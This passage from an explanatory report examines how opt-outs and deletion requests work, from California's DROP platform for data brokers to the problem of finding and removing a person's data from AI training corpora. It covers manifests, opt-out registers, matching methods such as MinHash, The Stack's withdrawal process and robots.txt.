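Opt-out signals are likely to become more common. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed the Opt Me Out Act, which CalPrivacy's *2025 Annual Report* lists among the year's new privacy laws. Starting in January 2027, the act requires browsers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal, so Californians will no longer have to find a browser or extension that supports one.

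### One request to every data broker

Opting out of one broker does little when hundreds sell a person's details, and most people could not name a broker that holds their data. California's Delete Act of 2023 therefore required CalPrivacy to build the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where residents can send one request to every registered broker. DROP opened to the public on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

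To file a request through DROP, a person must first pass a California residency check. A separate state system runs the check and sends DROP only the result. The person then enters identifiers that brokers might have for them, which DROP hashes. They receive a code they can use to check or edit the request later, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026).

CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* describes the brokers' side. DROP keeps six lists of hashed identifiers:

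- first and last name with date of birth and ZIP code;
- email address;
- phone number;
- mobile advertising ID, a number that identifies a phone to advertisers;
- first and last name with a vehicle identification number;
- connected TV identifier.

A broker has to download every list that could match its records, unless fewer lists would find exactly the same people. For example, if it has both an email address and a phone number for everyone in its records, either list is enough. If it has only an email address for some people and only a phone number for others, it needs both lists.

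The broker then converts its own records to DROP's standard form, which includes changing text to lower case and removing special characters, and hashes them by the same method, so that "O'Neill" and "oneill" match. What happens next depends on the result:

| What the broker finds | What it must do | Status that Daniel sees |
|---|---|---|
| One person matches | Delete all non-exempt data, including inferences such as "likely to buy a truck" | Deleted |
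| Several people share the identifier, such as a family phone number | Keep the data but stop selling or sharing it for all of them | Opted out |
| The law allows the broker to keep the data, as with public records | Nothing further for that data | Exempt |
| Nobody matches | Keep the identifier and check new records against it | Record not found |

The broker must also instruct its service providers and contractors to delete the data or apply the opt-out.

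Exact matching keeps a request from being applied to the wrong person, but it also misses records. Suppose one broker has only Daniel's name, date of birth and former ZIP code, while his request gives only his current ZIP code. The hashes will differ, so the broker will report "record not found" and his file will stay on sale. CalPrivacy says this status can mean either that the broker has no data about the person or that it could not locate them. Daniel cannot tell which, though adding more identifiers improves his chances of a match.

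Every broker can calculate the hashes, so a broker could recover all the phone numbers on the list by hashing the ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. The only safeguard is that the rules forbid brokers to use the data for anything except compliance.

### Deadlines and repeated deletion

A broker must currently download its lists at least once every 45 days, and then has up to 45 days to process them and report a status for each request. If a broker last downloaded its lists on 1 October, the day before Daniel filed his request, it has until 15 November to collect his request and until 30 December to report on it, so he might wait almost 90 days.

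California's Assembly Bill 883 replaces both 45-day limits with 30 days (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 883*, 2026), which reduces the longest wait to about 60 days. The governor approved the bill on 27 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 883*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Venable, *State Quick Hits*, 2026). A broker that cannot verify a deletion request must still treat it as an opt-out.

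Daniel does not have to file again if a broker obtains his data a second time. The broker must keep a suppression list and compare new records with it before selling or sharing them. It must also repeat the deletion in every cycle. If a broker reports "record not found" in December and then finds Daniel's email address on a mailing list it buys in March, it must delete his data and correct the status.

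These duties go further than a single erasure under the GDPR, which does not by itself require a company to keep checking new data for the same person. They would also suit training data, because a crawler may collect a deleted page again from another site.

A broker that fails to process requests may have to pay $200 per consumer per day. Leaving requests from 1,000 consumers unprocessed for 30 days could cost $6 million.

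### Results and enforcement so far

Participation in DROP has grown quickly from a small base. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* compared the early total with California's roughly 35 million internet users. By the beginning of October 2026, sign-ups had passed 550,000, or about 1.6% of those users, according to CalPrivacy. That is still a large change for many brokers, since most received few opt-out requests in 2024, before the platform existed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. Like most of the European controllers, many brokers were starting with procedures they had seldom used.

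CalPrivacy reports that 99% of the people who signed up had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. It describes these as results from the first three months of processing, but published them on 6 October, nine weeks after processing began.

The percentages are also weak evidence of compliance because there are over 650 registered brokers, and someone could be among the 99% after one deletion and hundreds of failures. Even a perfect system would not produce 650 deletions per person, because no broker has data about everyone. Judging compliance would require knowing how many brokers downloaded their lists on time and how many of the "not found" and "exempt" reports were correct. The figures count only the deletions that brokers themselves reported.

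Brokers must also publish yearly totals of the requests they received and the average and median number of days they took to respond, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. If they refuse a deletion, they must report the refusal and the legal provision they relied on, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. These records could help an auditor decide which brokers to examine, such as one that classified nearly everything as exempt or found far fewer people than competitors with similar data.

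Enforcement has concentrated on brokers that fail to register, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* lists first among CalPrivacy's priorities. This is a sensible place to start because unregistered brokers do not receive the deletion lists. IAPP's *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement* reports that CalPrivacy set up a Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force in November 2025 to find them. In August 2026 the agency announced three settlements with brokers that had not registered properly. The following month a Virginia broker agreed to honour requests made through DROP and to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. At the statutory rate of $200 a day, that is 182 days without registration.

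Neither the LocateSmarter decision nor the Virginia settlement depended on whether a broker had reported a deletion that never happened. Proving such a case would require access to the broker's database. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* mentions an industry letter in which brokers asked CalPrivacy to limit enforcement during the first year while they adjust.

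### Independent audits from 2028

From 1 January 2028, every broker must have an independent third party audit it every three years. The broker must keep the audit report for at least six years and give it to CalPrivacy within five business days of a written request. The broker does not have to publish the report, so Daniel may never learn what the auditor found.

The Delete Act defines the auditor's task only as determining whether the broker complies with this part of the law. It does not specify how many requests the auditor should check, whether anyone must search the live database, or what error rate would count as a failure. An auditor could satisfy the wording by reading a broker's policies and interviewing employees, which would repeat the main weakness of the European survey. Detailed audit rules would have to settle these points before anyone could compare different brokers' reports.

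DROP nevertheless lets auditors compare a broker's log with an independent list, because the state has its own copy of every request. A company that receives requests directly through its own form could lose one without leaving a trace.

The auditor can also test the deletions directly by hashing every identifier in the broker's current database, using the same standard form and hashing method, and comparing the results with the deletion lists. They could then investigate each match. Some matches would be legitimate, such as public records or data about several people who share a phone number, but an unexplained match would be good evidence of a failure. The test would still miss the file with Daniel's former ZIP code. To find it, the auditor would have to look for near matches, such as records with the same name and date of birth.

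### How brokers resemble AI developers

Data brokers and developers that scrape the web both collect information about people who have no account with them. Those people have no settings page where they can turn off the collection, and they rarely know which companies have their data. DROP deals with this by requiring brokers to retrieve deletion requests from a central platform. A similar system could work for AI developers. A person would register once, and each developer would have to check a shared list before assembling a new corpus.

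Matching deletion requests to records would be much harder in a training corpus. A broker sells information about particular people, so it stores the email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth that tell one Daniel O'Neill from another. DROP relies on those identifiers, but a forum post in a training corpus usually isn't labeled with them. Software could hash every email address in the text and compare the hashes with DROP's list, but this would find only pages that contain Daniel's address. It would miss an article that discusses him only by name. A match might also be a club newsletter in which he is one of 80 members, and someone would have to decide whether to remove the whole document.

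The law also treats data brokers and AI developers differently. The Delete Act defines a broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. A developer that scrapes text to train a model and never sells the text probably falls outside that definition. Even a registered broker may keep publicly available information, and most scraped text is public.

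The Delete Act reaches AI training where brokers supply the data. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025) added to what brokers must disclose. They now have to report whether they sold or shared personal data in the past year with developers of generative AI, as well as with recipients such as foreign actors and government agencies, according to Cases of Note's *California's SB 361* (2025). The law counts as a developer anyone who designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" a generative AI system, but LexBlog notes that it does not explain what a substantial modification is. It is therefore unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model qualifies.

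A "yes" in the registry means that the broker provided personal data to at least one AI developer. It does not identify the people in the data or prove that the developer used it for training. An auditor would still need the sales contract, a copy or fingerprint of the files, and the developer's records.

Deletion through DROP may also come too late. Suppose a broker sold Daniel's profile to an AI developer in June and deleted its own copy in November. The Delete Act requires the broker to pass the deletion instruction to its service providers and contractors, but its deletion rules do not mention customers that have already bought the data. The broker could truthfully report the profile as "deleted" while the developer still had a copy.

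From 1 January 2027, Daniel will have a better claim against the developer itself, if the CCPA covers that developer. Senate Bill 923, which the governor signed on 27 September 2026, extends the CCPA's deletion right to information a business obtained from someone other than the consumer. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) adds that businesses may keep a suppression list so that their next data purchase does not restore what they deleted. Exemptions such as the one for publicly available information still apply. Daniel would also have to find out which developer bought his profile, and the broker need not name the developer in its registry entry.

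## How training data differs from application data

Even if Daniel learned which AI developer had bought his profile, the developer would still have to find it among billions of web pages. Unlike application data, these pages are not labelled with account numbers or email addresses.

| | Application data | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Account number or email address | Usually none, only names in free text |
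| Who supplied the data | Mostly the person | Often somebody writing about them |
| Copies | Replicas, backups and exports, which the company could list | Reposts, quotations and repeated crawls, in unknown numbers |
| What permission attaches to | The person | A person, a web address or a licence |
| Editing | Software can delete a single row | The developer usually has to rebuild files |

Other people supply much of the text, so Marta may not know that a page about her exists and may be unable to tell the developer where to look. Permissions are also harder to apply, because an objection under the GDPR covers a person's data, whereas a robots.txt rule covers web addresses and a licence covers a work or a dataset. A blogger who welcomes crawlers and publishes everything under an open licence cannot waive the rights of the people he writes about. According to the EDPB, the lack of a robots.txt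 file does not amount to consent either. To act on Marta's objection, a developer has to work out which addresses and datasets contain text about her.

Training data is awkward to edit because of how developers prepare the text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes this preparation for a small open model. The model's training mix contains about 450 billion *tokens* (words or word fragments), roughly 80% of them from the web. Software joins the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cuts the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. A document can start in one window and end in the next, and removing it would shift the contents of every later window. Deleting the document from the source files and generating the windows again is simpler.

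France's data protection authority, the CNIL, sees less of a contrast. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) describes requests about training datasets as "quite comparable" to requests about other large datasets, and treats only the trained model as a new kind of problem. The comparison is reasonable for editing, since companies routinely rewrite very large files. It is less convincing for finding one person in the text, which takes up a good part of the CNIL's own advice.

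### Text from a developer's own users

Chats and posts from a developer's own users start out as application data, though discussions of training data often lump them together with scraped text. Every message has an account number, so the company knows whose text it has and can offer an opt-out. When the UK's data protection regulator made a statement on generative AI training in September 2024, the trade association techUK welcomed "a clear opt-out for users" in *Statement by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on Generative AI training* (2024). Before each export, the company can compare accounts with its list of objections and leave out the matching rows. An auditor can ask for the export code, the list as it stood that day and the number of rows excluded, then pick some accounts that opted out and search the export for them.

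This advantage lasts only as long as the identifier does. Suppose Marta also uses a chatbot. On 1 March, the company that owns it exports conversations for training and replaces the account numbers with random row numbers. Marta opts out on 3 March. If the company kept a separate table linking row numbers to accounts, it can remove her 40 conversations from the export within minutes. If it destroyed the table to protect users' privacy, it has to search the text for her, as it would with a scraped page. Once it has trained a model on the export, deleting the rows does not remove their influence from the weights.

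Users also write about other people. If Marta pastes an angry email from a former client into the chatbot and asks for help with a reply, the company stores his words under her account. The company can easily find the conversation if it is looking for Marta's data, but not if it is looking for the client's, because he has no account to search for.

Some scraped data, however, is easy to trace to people. The EDPB gives the example of a developer who fine-tunes a model on discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, including their full names, email addresses and participant numbers. That developer has to inform each of them individually. For 20 years of social media and forum pages that contain no direct identifiers, a public notice and some safeguards can be enough. A deletion request from a member of the closed group would be about as simple to fulfill as one from a customer.

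### When the developer cannot identify the person

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a controller whose purposes do not require it to identify people need not keep or collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify a person who has written to it, it must tell them so where possible. Articles 15 to 20, which include the rights of access and erasure, then do not apply unless the person provides additional information that makes identification possible.

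Without this rule, a developer might have to index everyone who appears in its corpus just to answer the few who make requests, and that index would threaten privacy more than the corpus does.

Article 11 gives a developer little basis for refusing its own users' requests. VeraSafe's *Recital 57 Additional data for identification purposes* reproduces the GDPR recital, which says that a controller should not refuse extra identifying information from the person and that logging in with the usual credentials counts as identification. A company that still has the table linking Marta's account to her conversations cannot plausibly claim that it doesn't know which ones are hers.

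Article 11's exemption does not cover the right to object, which is in Article 21. This gives limited help to people whose data was scraped, because Article 12(2) still lets a controller refuse an objection if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person.

Controllers sometimes overlook that the burden of proof is on them. IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require identification* criticises using Article 11 as a general argument for rejecting requests. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies the same wording, takes a similar view in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, its response to a 2024 consultation. It says developers have to assess each case separately and offer people an easy way to provide more information. Trade bodies had argued that if a developer cannot tell whom the data in a model relates to, the data is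 not personal at all. Whatever its merits for model weights, this argument is weak for a training corpus, where anyone can read the words "Marta Silva, a translator in Lisbon". The ICO received 28 responses to the consultation, but no clear, verifiable evidence of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights.

Marta could send a username, an image or the addresses of the pages concerned, as the CNIL suggests. If a corpus is too large for keyword searches, the developer can ask for those addresses and look them up in an index of everything it scraped. Users of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, can already do this.

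But the CNIL no longer requires developers to keep the URLs. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) stated that a scraper "must retain the domain names, but also the URLs". The January 2026 version lists keeping every URL as one possible method and requires the controller to document its sources sufficiently. An auditor relying on the newer version could not treat a missing URL list as a violation in itself, even though Marta would lose her most precise way to find a page.

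Other safeguards also make a person's data harder to find in a training corpus. According to Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France*, the CNIL advises developers to prevent anyone from combining a person's posts, for example by replacing identifiers with a different random pseudonym in each piece of content. Marta's forum name might become "user 8812" in one post and "user 3057" in another. This would prevent anyone from building a profile of her from the corpus, but it would also make a search for her username fail.

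*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and five others have made or promised changes, including better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO still considers it hard for developers to comply with the law under current training practices, and it has taken the matter to the government.

### Searching for one blog post

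Suppose Marta's former client published his side of their quarrel on his blog and named her. An AI developer with which she has no account crawled the web twice and saved seven versions of the story. Its deduplication software, which removes a document only if its text is identical to another's, removed one and left six in the corpus. Marta sends the developer the blog post's address and asks it to delete everything about her.

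The developer can search for that address, for the post's *fingerprint*, or for her name. A fingerprint is a hash of a document's text, so it matches only if every character is the same.

| Document in the corpus | URL search | Fingerprint search | Search for "Marta Silva" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blog post from the second crawl, with three new comments | Found | Missed | Found |
| Identical copy of the original post on a site that republishes blogs | Missed | Found | Found |
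| Copy on a translators' forum, with "M. S." instead of her name | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Newsletter quoting two sentences, one with her name | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Portuguese translation | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Japanese translation, with her name in Japanese characters | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The URL search and the fingerprint search each find one document. The name search finds those two and two others, so running all three still leaves two documents in place. Software that looks for long runs of shared words would probably also find the forum copy, but not the Japanese translation, which shares no words with the original.

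The seventh version was the blog post from the first crawl. Its text was identical to the copy on the republishing site, and the software happened to keep the republished copy. If the developer had crawled only once, a search for the blog's address would have found nothing, even though the full text remained in the corpus under the republishing site's address. The developer can avoid this by recording the addresses of the duplicates it discards.

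Partial deduplication is not unusual. *OPEN-1B* combines two large collections of web text, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, without removing near-duplicates that occur in both. It describes a training run in which "no document is seen twice", but a page in both collections can still appear twice in slightly different forms.

Searching by name finds the most copies, but also the most unrelated documents. Marta Silva is a common name in Portugal and Brazil, so the results might include a swimmer's race times, a doctoral student's acknowledgements and an obituary. Deleting all of them would remove other people's data from the corpus without their asking. The search would also find novels that credit this Marta as their translator, and she may well want to keep those in the corpus. Requiring the word "translator" nearby would exclude the swimmer but could also miss the newsletter if the two quoted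 sentences do not mention her job. Somebody has to read the results, and may need to ask Marta for more details to tell her from others with the same name.

The developer should therefore tell Marta which searches it ran. After the URL search, it can truthfully say that it has deleted the page at the address she supplied. It would be false to say that the corpus no longer contains data about her, even after all three searches.

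### Where datasets lose their history

A developer that runs its own web crawler can save the address and date of every page. Many developers instead start from datasets that others have collected, combined and renamed, so they depend on the *provenance* that comes with the data, the record of where it came from, when, under what terms, and what people have done to it since.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, audited 44 popular collections containing 1,858 fine-tuning datasets to see how much of this record survives (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). They gathered licence information from GitHub, the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face and the accompanying papers, and looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data rather than to the code. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest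 conditions.

More than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified". Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were labelled with a different category of use from the one the author intended, often a more permissive one. Researchers reduced the unspecified share from over 72% to 30% by going back to the original sources, so much of the missing information evidently existed but had not been passed on with the data.

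The audit covered licences and fine-tuning data, so its percentages do not measure how often compilers of a web corpus lose track of a page about a person. They are still discouraging, because a licence is a short, standard label with its own field on the hosting site. An individual's objection usually has no field, so it is even less likely to survive when somebody repackages the dataset. A second audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), examined the restrictions that websites place on crawlers.

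*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from datasets through models to finished software, starting from 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. Model pages often gave incomplete dataset names, for instance omitting the organisation that published the dataset, so the researchers had to search Hugging Face to identify the datasets. An auditor checking whether a model was trained on a particular dataset would face the same task.

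*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 136,890 of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, or 7.1%, had their training datasets listed in the site's metadata, so most have no dataset name to look up. Among the items it checked for licence documents, 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models had the full licence text and required notices, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. Programmers have long put a licence file in a project's main folder, while Hugging Face relies on labels and descriptive pages. Better habits could presumably narrow the gap.

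The 7.1% figure is a poor guide to the records that leading developers keep internally, because it includes a great many minor variants uploaded by hobbyists, and several of those developers do not publish their main models on the site at all. Such a low share does still limit what outsiders can study. The newest of these licence audits, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), again covers only models with declared training data and relies on licence labels that uploaders chose themselves.

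Marta may also know the source of the data without knowing what the developer did with it, a distinction that *What Carries Forward?* (2026) draws in a study of what developers disclose from one model release to the next. If a developer announces that it used Common Crawl, she can check whether the client's post is in that archive, but not whether the developer's filters removed it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a minimum record for each component of a corpus: its sources, how the developer collected it, its licence and restrictions, the rules for filtering and deduplication, and the dataset versions used in training. This would supply much of the information that the licence audits found missing. But a component can be an entire web crawl with billions of pages, and for Marta's request the developer would need the same information about individual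 documents.

### What the EDPB's draft asks of scrapers

The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026 set out what a developer should do before, during and after scraping personal data. They cover only data from outside the developer's organisation; other rules apply to data from its own users. The draft mixes firm instructions with suggestions, which matters to anyone using it as a checklist.

| Measure | Status in the draft | Evidence an auditor could request |
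|---|---|---|
| Define precise collection criteria; map and inventory the data | "Should", before collection | Dated criteria and inventory |
| Exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA | "Should", before collection | Crawler settings and list of excluded sites |
| Filter out data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers | "Should", during and after collection | Filter code and samples of the filtered text |
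| Record when the developer scraped the data | Recommended as far as possible | A timestamp for each page |
| Publish a searchable list of domains and URLs, with dates | Good practice where possible | The list itself |
| Let people register an objection in advance | Possible safeguard | The opt-out list and the code that checks it |
| Delete or anonymise unnecessary data as soon as possible | Possible safeguard | Retention schedule and deletion log |

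The last two measures are among the safeguards a developer can adopt if people's interests would otherwise outweigh its own. These safeguards must go beyond what the law already requires. A developer that passes the balancing test without them could argue that it does not have to offer an opt-out list, although the GDPR's general limits on keeping data would still apply.

The EDPB recommends timestamps so that a developer can show how up to date its data is. They are just as useful for checking whether the developer honored requests. If Marta objected on 3 March and the corpus contains a page that the crawler saved on 10 March, the developer failed to apply her objection to new data. If the crawler saved the page in January, the developer failed to remove old data. Without dates, an auditor could not tell which failure occurred.

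The opt-out list would help Marta with only some of the text about her. As the EDPB describes it, people name websites or platforms and provide information that identifies them there. The list works for a forum where she posts under a username, but she has no username on her former client's blog, and she would have to know about the blog before she could list it.

Early deletion can also make later checks harder. If the developer deletes the raw pages along with their addresses and dates, it holds less personal data but can no longer show which pages it used. Keeping a list of addresses, dates and fingerprints after deleting the text would preserve some of the evidence. An address can contain a person's name, so the developer would have to protect this list too.

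Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the draft with acknowledging that a controller may not know what it has collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but objects that the requirements do not always reflect this. The criticism is fair where the EDPB insists on full accountability for datasets whose contents nobody can list. It applies less to the measures that apply to whole websites, because a developer can exclude a site, record when it was captured and publish its web addresses without knowing who appears on the pages, and an auditor can check all three.

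The guidelines are not final. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only the July version. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which cover the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, took a year from draft to adoption, and the guidelines on legitimate interest took two. At that pace, the final text on scraping would arrive between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028, and its requirements may differ from the draft's.

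## Recording and applying opt-outs and deletions in a training corpus

A developer can honour opt-outs before training without waiting for the EDPB's final text. It can borrow most of the procedure from deletion routines in ordinary software. It lists what the corpus contains, records each request, removes matching documents, and checks later crawls against a suppression list. Two open projects, the code dataset The Stack and the Swiss language model Apertus, have published how they did this. Large companies offer their users opt-out settings and objection forms but disclose much less about what they do after a user submits a request.

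### The corpus manifest

A *corpus manifest* is a list of every document in one version of a training corpus, with its source, date and fingerprint. For the developer whose crawler saved the blog post about Marta, two entries might look like this:

| Document | Address | Saved | Fingerprint | Identical copies discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58201 | Site that republishes blogs | 12 January | 9f3c… | Former client's blog, 11 January |
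| 77410 | Former client's blog | 14 February | a41e… | None |

The fingerprints differ because readers had added three comments to the blog post by February. The last column lets a search for the blog's address find both documents. Other useful columns would give the licence, the site's robots.txt rules on the day of the crawl, and, if the developer did not crawl the page itself, the dataset it came from.

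Such a list takes little storage. At 200 bytes per entry, a manifest for three billion documents takes up 600 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. But a developer can record an item's source address only if it received one. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with the images added to the model's training data. Some image datasets gave only the address of the server hosting each picture, or the name of another dataset, and not the page where the picture had appeared. The team recorded that it could not apply website opt-outs to those datasets. An auditor can at least see from such an entry where opt-outs were not applied.

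A developer could also rewrite its manifest after a complaint. To guard against that, it can publish a *commitment*, a short cryptographic value that no longer matches the manifest if anyone changes it.

### The opt-out register

The developer needs a second list for the requests themselves. Here are two entries, one for Marta and one for the translators' forum where someone reposted the story:

| | Marta | Translators' forum |
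|---|---|---|
| Date | Request received 3 March | robots.txt read 9 March |
| Scope | All text about her | Every page on the forum |
| Rules out | Storage and training | Training |
| Match by | Address, text of the post, name | Domain |
| First applied in | Corpus version 8 | Corpus version 8 |

If Marta's entry contained only her name and the word "objected", nobody could later tell whether the developer should have removed one page or everything about her. The last row shows, for each request, the first version of the corpus without the text. If the developer began training a model on version 7 in April, an auditor can see from the register that it had received Marta's request a month earlier and had not applied it to that version.

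A developer needs to track dates more carefully for opt-out signals than for opt-out requests sent by letter, because a site owner can change robots.txt at any time without telling anyone. The developer should save a dated copy whenever it reads the file. Otherwise it can't show what the rules were when it crawled the site.

### Matching requests to documents

The searches by address, fingerprint and name all missed the forum copy of the story about Marta, in which "M. S." replaced her name. A search for near-duplicates would have found it.

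To find near-duplicates, software breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. The software hashes every run in a document and keeps only the smallest value. The probability that two documents have the same smallest value is equal to *s*. The software repeats this with 100 different hash functions, sorts the results into 20 groups of five, and compares two documents in full only if they agree on all five values in at least one group. The probability of that is:

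```
1 − (1 − s^5)^20
```

The software has a chance of over 99.9% of finding a document with a similarity of 0.8, 47% at a similarity of 0.5, and about 5% at 0.3. If the blog post has 400 words and contains Marta's full name three times, changing the name alters 18 of its 396 five-word runs. The forum copy then has a similarity of 0.91, so the software will almost certainly find it. A 1,000-word newsletter that quotes 40 words of the post has a similarity of only 0.03, so the software will almost certainly miss it.

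| Match by | In its favour | Against it | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address or domain | Fast, and others can repeat it | Misses copies elsewhere | Website opt-outs |
| Fingerprint | Almost no false matches | One changed character defeats it | Repeated crawls, purchased files |
| Near-duplicate | Finds edited copies | Misses short quotations and translations | Reposted articles |
| Name | Finds quotations and many translations | Finds namesakes, so someone must read the results | Requests from individuals |

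The developer can combine these methods by looking up the address Marta supplied, searching for copies of that page's text, and then searching the rest of the corpus for her name. For a licence term, it can usually filter the manifest by dataset or licence without searching the text.

### Rebuilding the corpus and checking later crawls

After finding the matches, the developer removes them from the source files, regenerates the training windows and saves a new manifest. Comparing the old and new manifests shows which documents disappeared. Each missing document should have an entry in the deletion log with the request number and the method that found it. The log should also list matches the developer kept, such as the novels that credit Marta as their translator. To test the procedure, the developer could plant a few invented documents, submit requests about them, and check whether they are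 gone from the next version.

The rebuild has to cover files made earlier from the corpus. Xu and colleagues convert images and audio into tokens once and reuse the tokens in later training runs. This saves a lot of computing, but deleting only the original image would leave a usable version in the token files.

A rebuild can't always apply an opt-out immediately. Xu and colleagues freeze the list of datasets before each stage of training, because changing it mid-stage would make the software repeat or skip documents without warning. If other developers work the same way, an opt-out that arrives during a stage can't be applied until the next one, and the register should record the delay.

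The developer then has to apply the suppression list at two points. Before a crawl, the crawler checks addresses and domains against the list so that it does not fetch excluded pages. After the crawl, other software compares the new text with stored fingerprints and MinHash values, which can reveal a copy at an address not on the list. California's rules for data brokers require similar checks on newly acquired records. Searching new text for Marta's name, however, means keeping her name on file. The developer could store a keyed hash of the name instead, but would then have to hash every pair of neighbouring words in the new text to find a match.

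### The Stack

The programmers whose code is in The Stack had a much easier search. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the dataset in October 2022. It contains code from public GitHub repositories (project folders) whose licences allow broad reuse. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) points out that many programmers chose those licences before recent code-writing models appeared, so BigCode also let them withdraw their code.

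Programmers can enter their GitHub username on a page called "Am I in The Stack" to see which of their repositories the dataset includes. They then submit an opt-out request on GitHub while logged in. BigCode's software checks that the username on the request matches the owner of the repositories. BigCode stores the validated request with pointers to the code, and leaves that code out of future versions. According to *The Stack* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, a request covered all of a user's public repositories, and BigCode planned to allow requests for single repositories or files later.

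The procedure resembles deletion from an ordinary database, because each repository carries its owner's username. By the first cut-off date, 31 October 2022, nine people had asked to withdraw 299 repositories. BigCode had already excluded 161 of them because they lacked a permissive licence, and it removed the other 138 in version 1.1, according to *SantaCoder* (2023). Version 1.2, from March 2023, covered requests received by February. By the time BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model, 44 people had opted out.

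Forty-four withdrawals is very few for a dataset of this size, but the people who did not withdraw did not necessarily agree to the use of their code. BigCode also held interviews and workshops with 50 people, and none of those interviewed wanted to withdraw. They had heard of the dataset, though, and most programmers whose code is in it probably have not. Some people who withdrew said BigCode should have asked for permission first, or that using their code without payment was unfair.

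Anyone who accepts the terms can check the removals by downloading a new version and searching it for a withdrawn repository. Few other training datasets allow this. The 102 terabytes of source material from which BigCode selected the dataset are harder to check because only the project's stewards have access to them. They keep this material partly to trace where code came from. A programmer who wants every copy deleted would have to ask about that collection as well.

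Copies that other people had downloaded are a bigger problem. The Stack had been downloaded 50,200 times by 3 May 2023. Users must agree to update to the newest usable version and to impose the same terms on anyone they share the data with, but Hughes and colleagues describe no way of checking whether they do. The first Apertus model, released in September 2025, used StarCoderData, a processed copy of version 1.2. Unless somebody had updated that copy, code that a programmer withdrew in the summer of 2023 would still have been in the model's training data two years later. The Apertus team took opt-outs more seriously than most developers, so less careful developers have probably done worse.

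Withdrawal also does not remove copies that other people have made in their own repositories, as permissive licences allow. BigCode could find identical files by their fingerprints, but it would then have to decide whether the original author's request overrides the wishes of the person who lawfully copied the code.

BigCode kept the opt-out for The Stack v2, which draws mainly on Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. BigCode had already removed opted-out code in version 1.1, although *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) presents the opt-out as new in v2.

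### What a robots.txt file can express

Websites have no shared login like GitHub's, so their owners mostly state their wishes in robots.txt. This is a text file at the top level of a site that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. It dates from 1994, and following it is voluntary, as *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) explains. The translators' forum might use this one:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
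Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
```

The first rule bars OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, from the whole site. The second bars all other crawlers from the members' pages only. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, may therefore still add the discussions to its archive, where any developer can get them for training. To prevent this, the forum has to name CCBot and every other crawler it knows of.

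Many sites have added such rules since ChatGPT appeared. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) counted 143 crawlers that site owners in its sample had allowed before November 2022 and have explicitly banned since. Seventy-one domains banned all robots, which can also remove a site from search results. The research summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that growth in AI-related rules slowed after an initial surge, and that a small but growing number of sites explicitly invite AI crawlers.

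A forum may want to appear in search results but not in training data, whereas robots.txt sets rules by crawler rather than by use. To address this, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025. The group's 2025 drafts define a small vocabulary of uses and let a site state its preferences in robots.txt or in a header that the server sends with each page. A line such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` would mean that the owner does not want the content used to train AI models. Because a header can go with a single file, a photographer could attach a preference to each picture.

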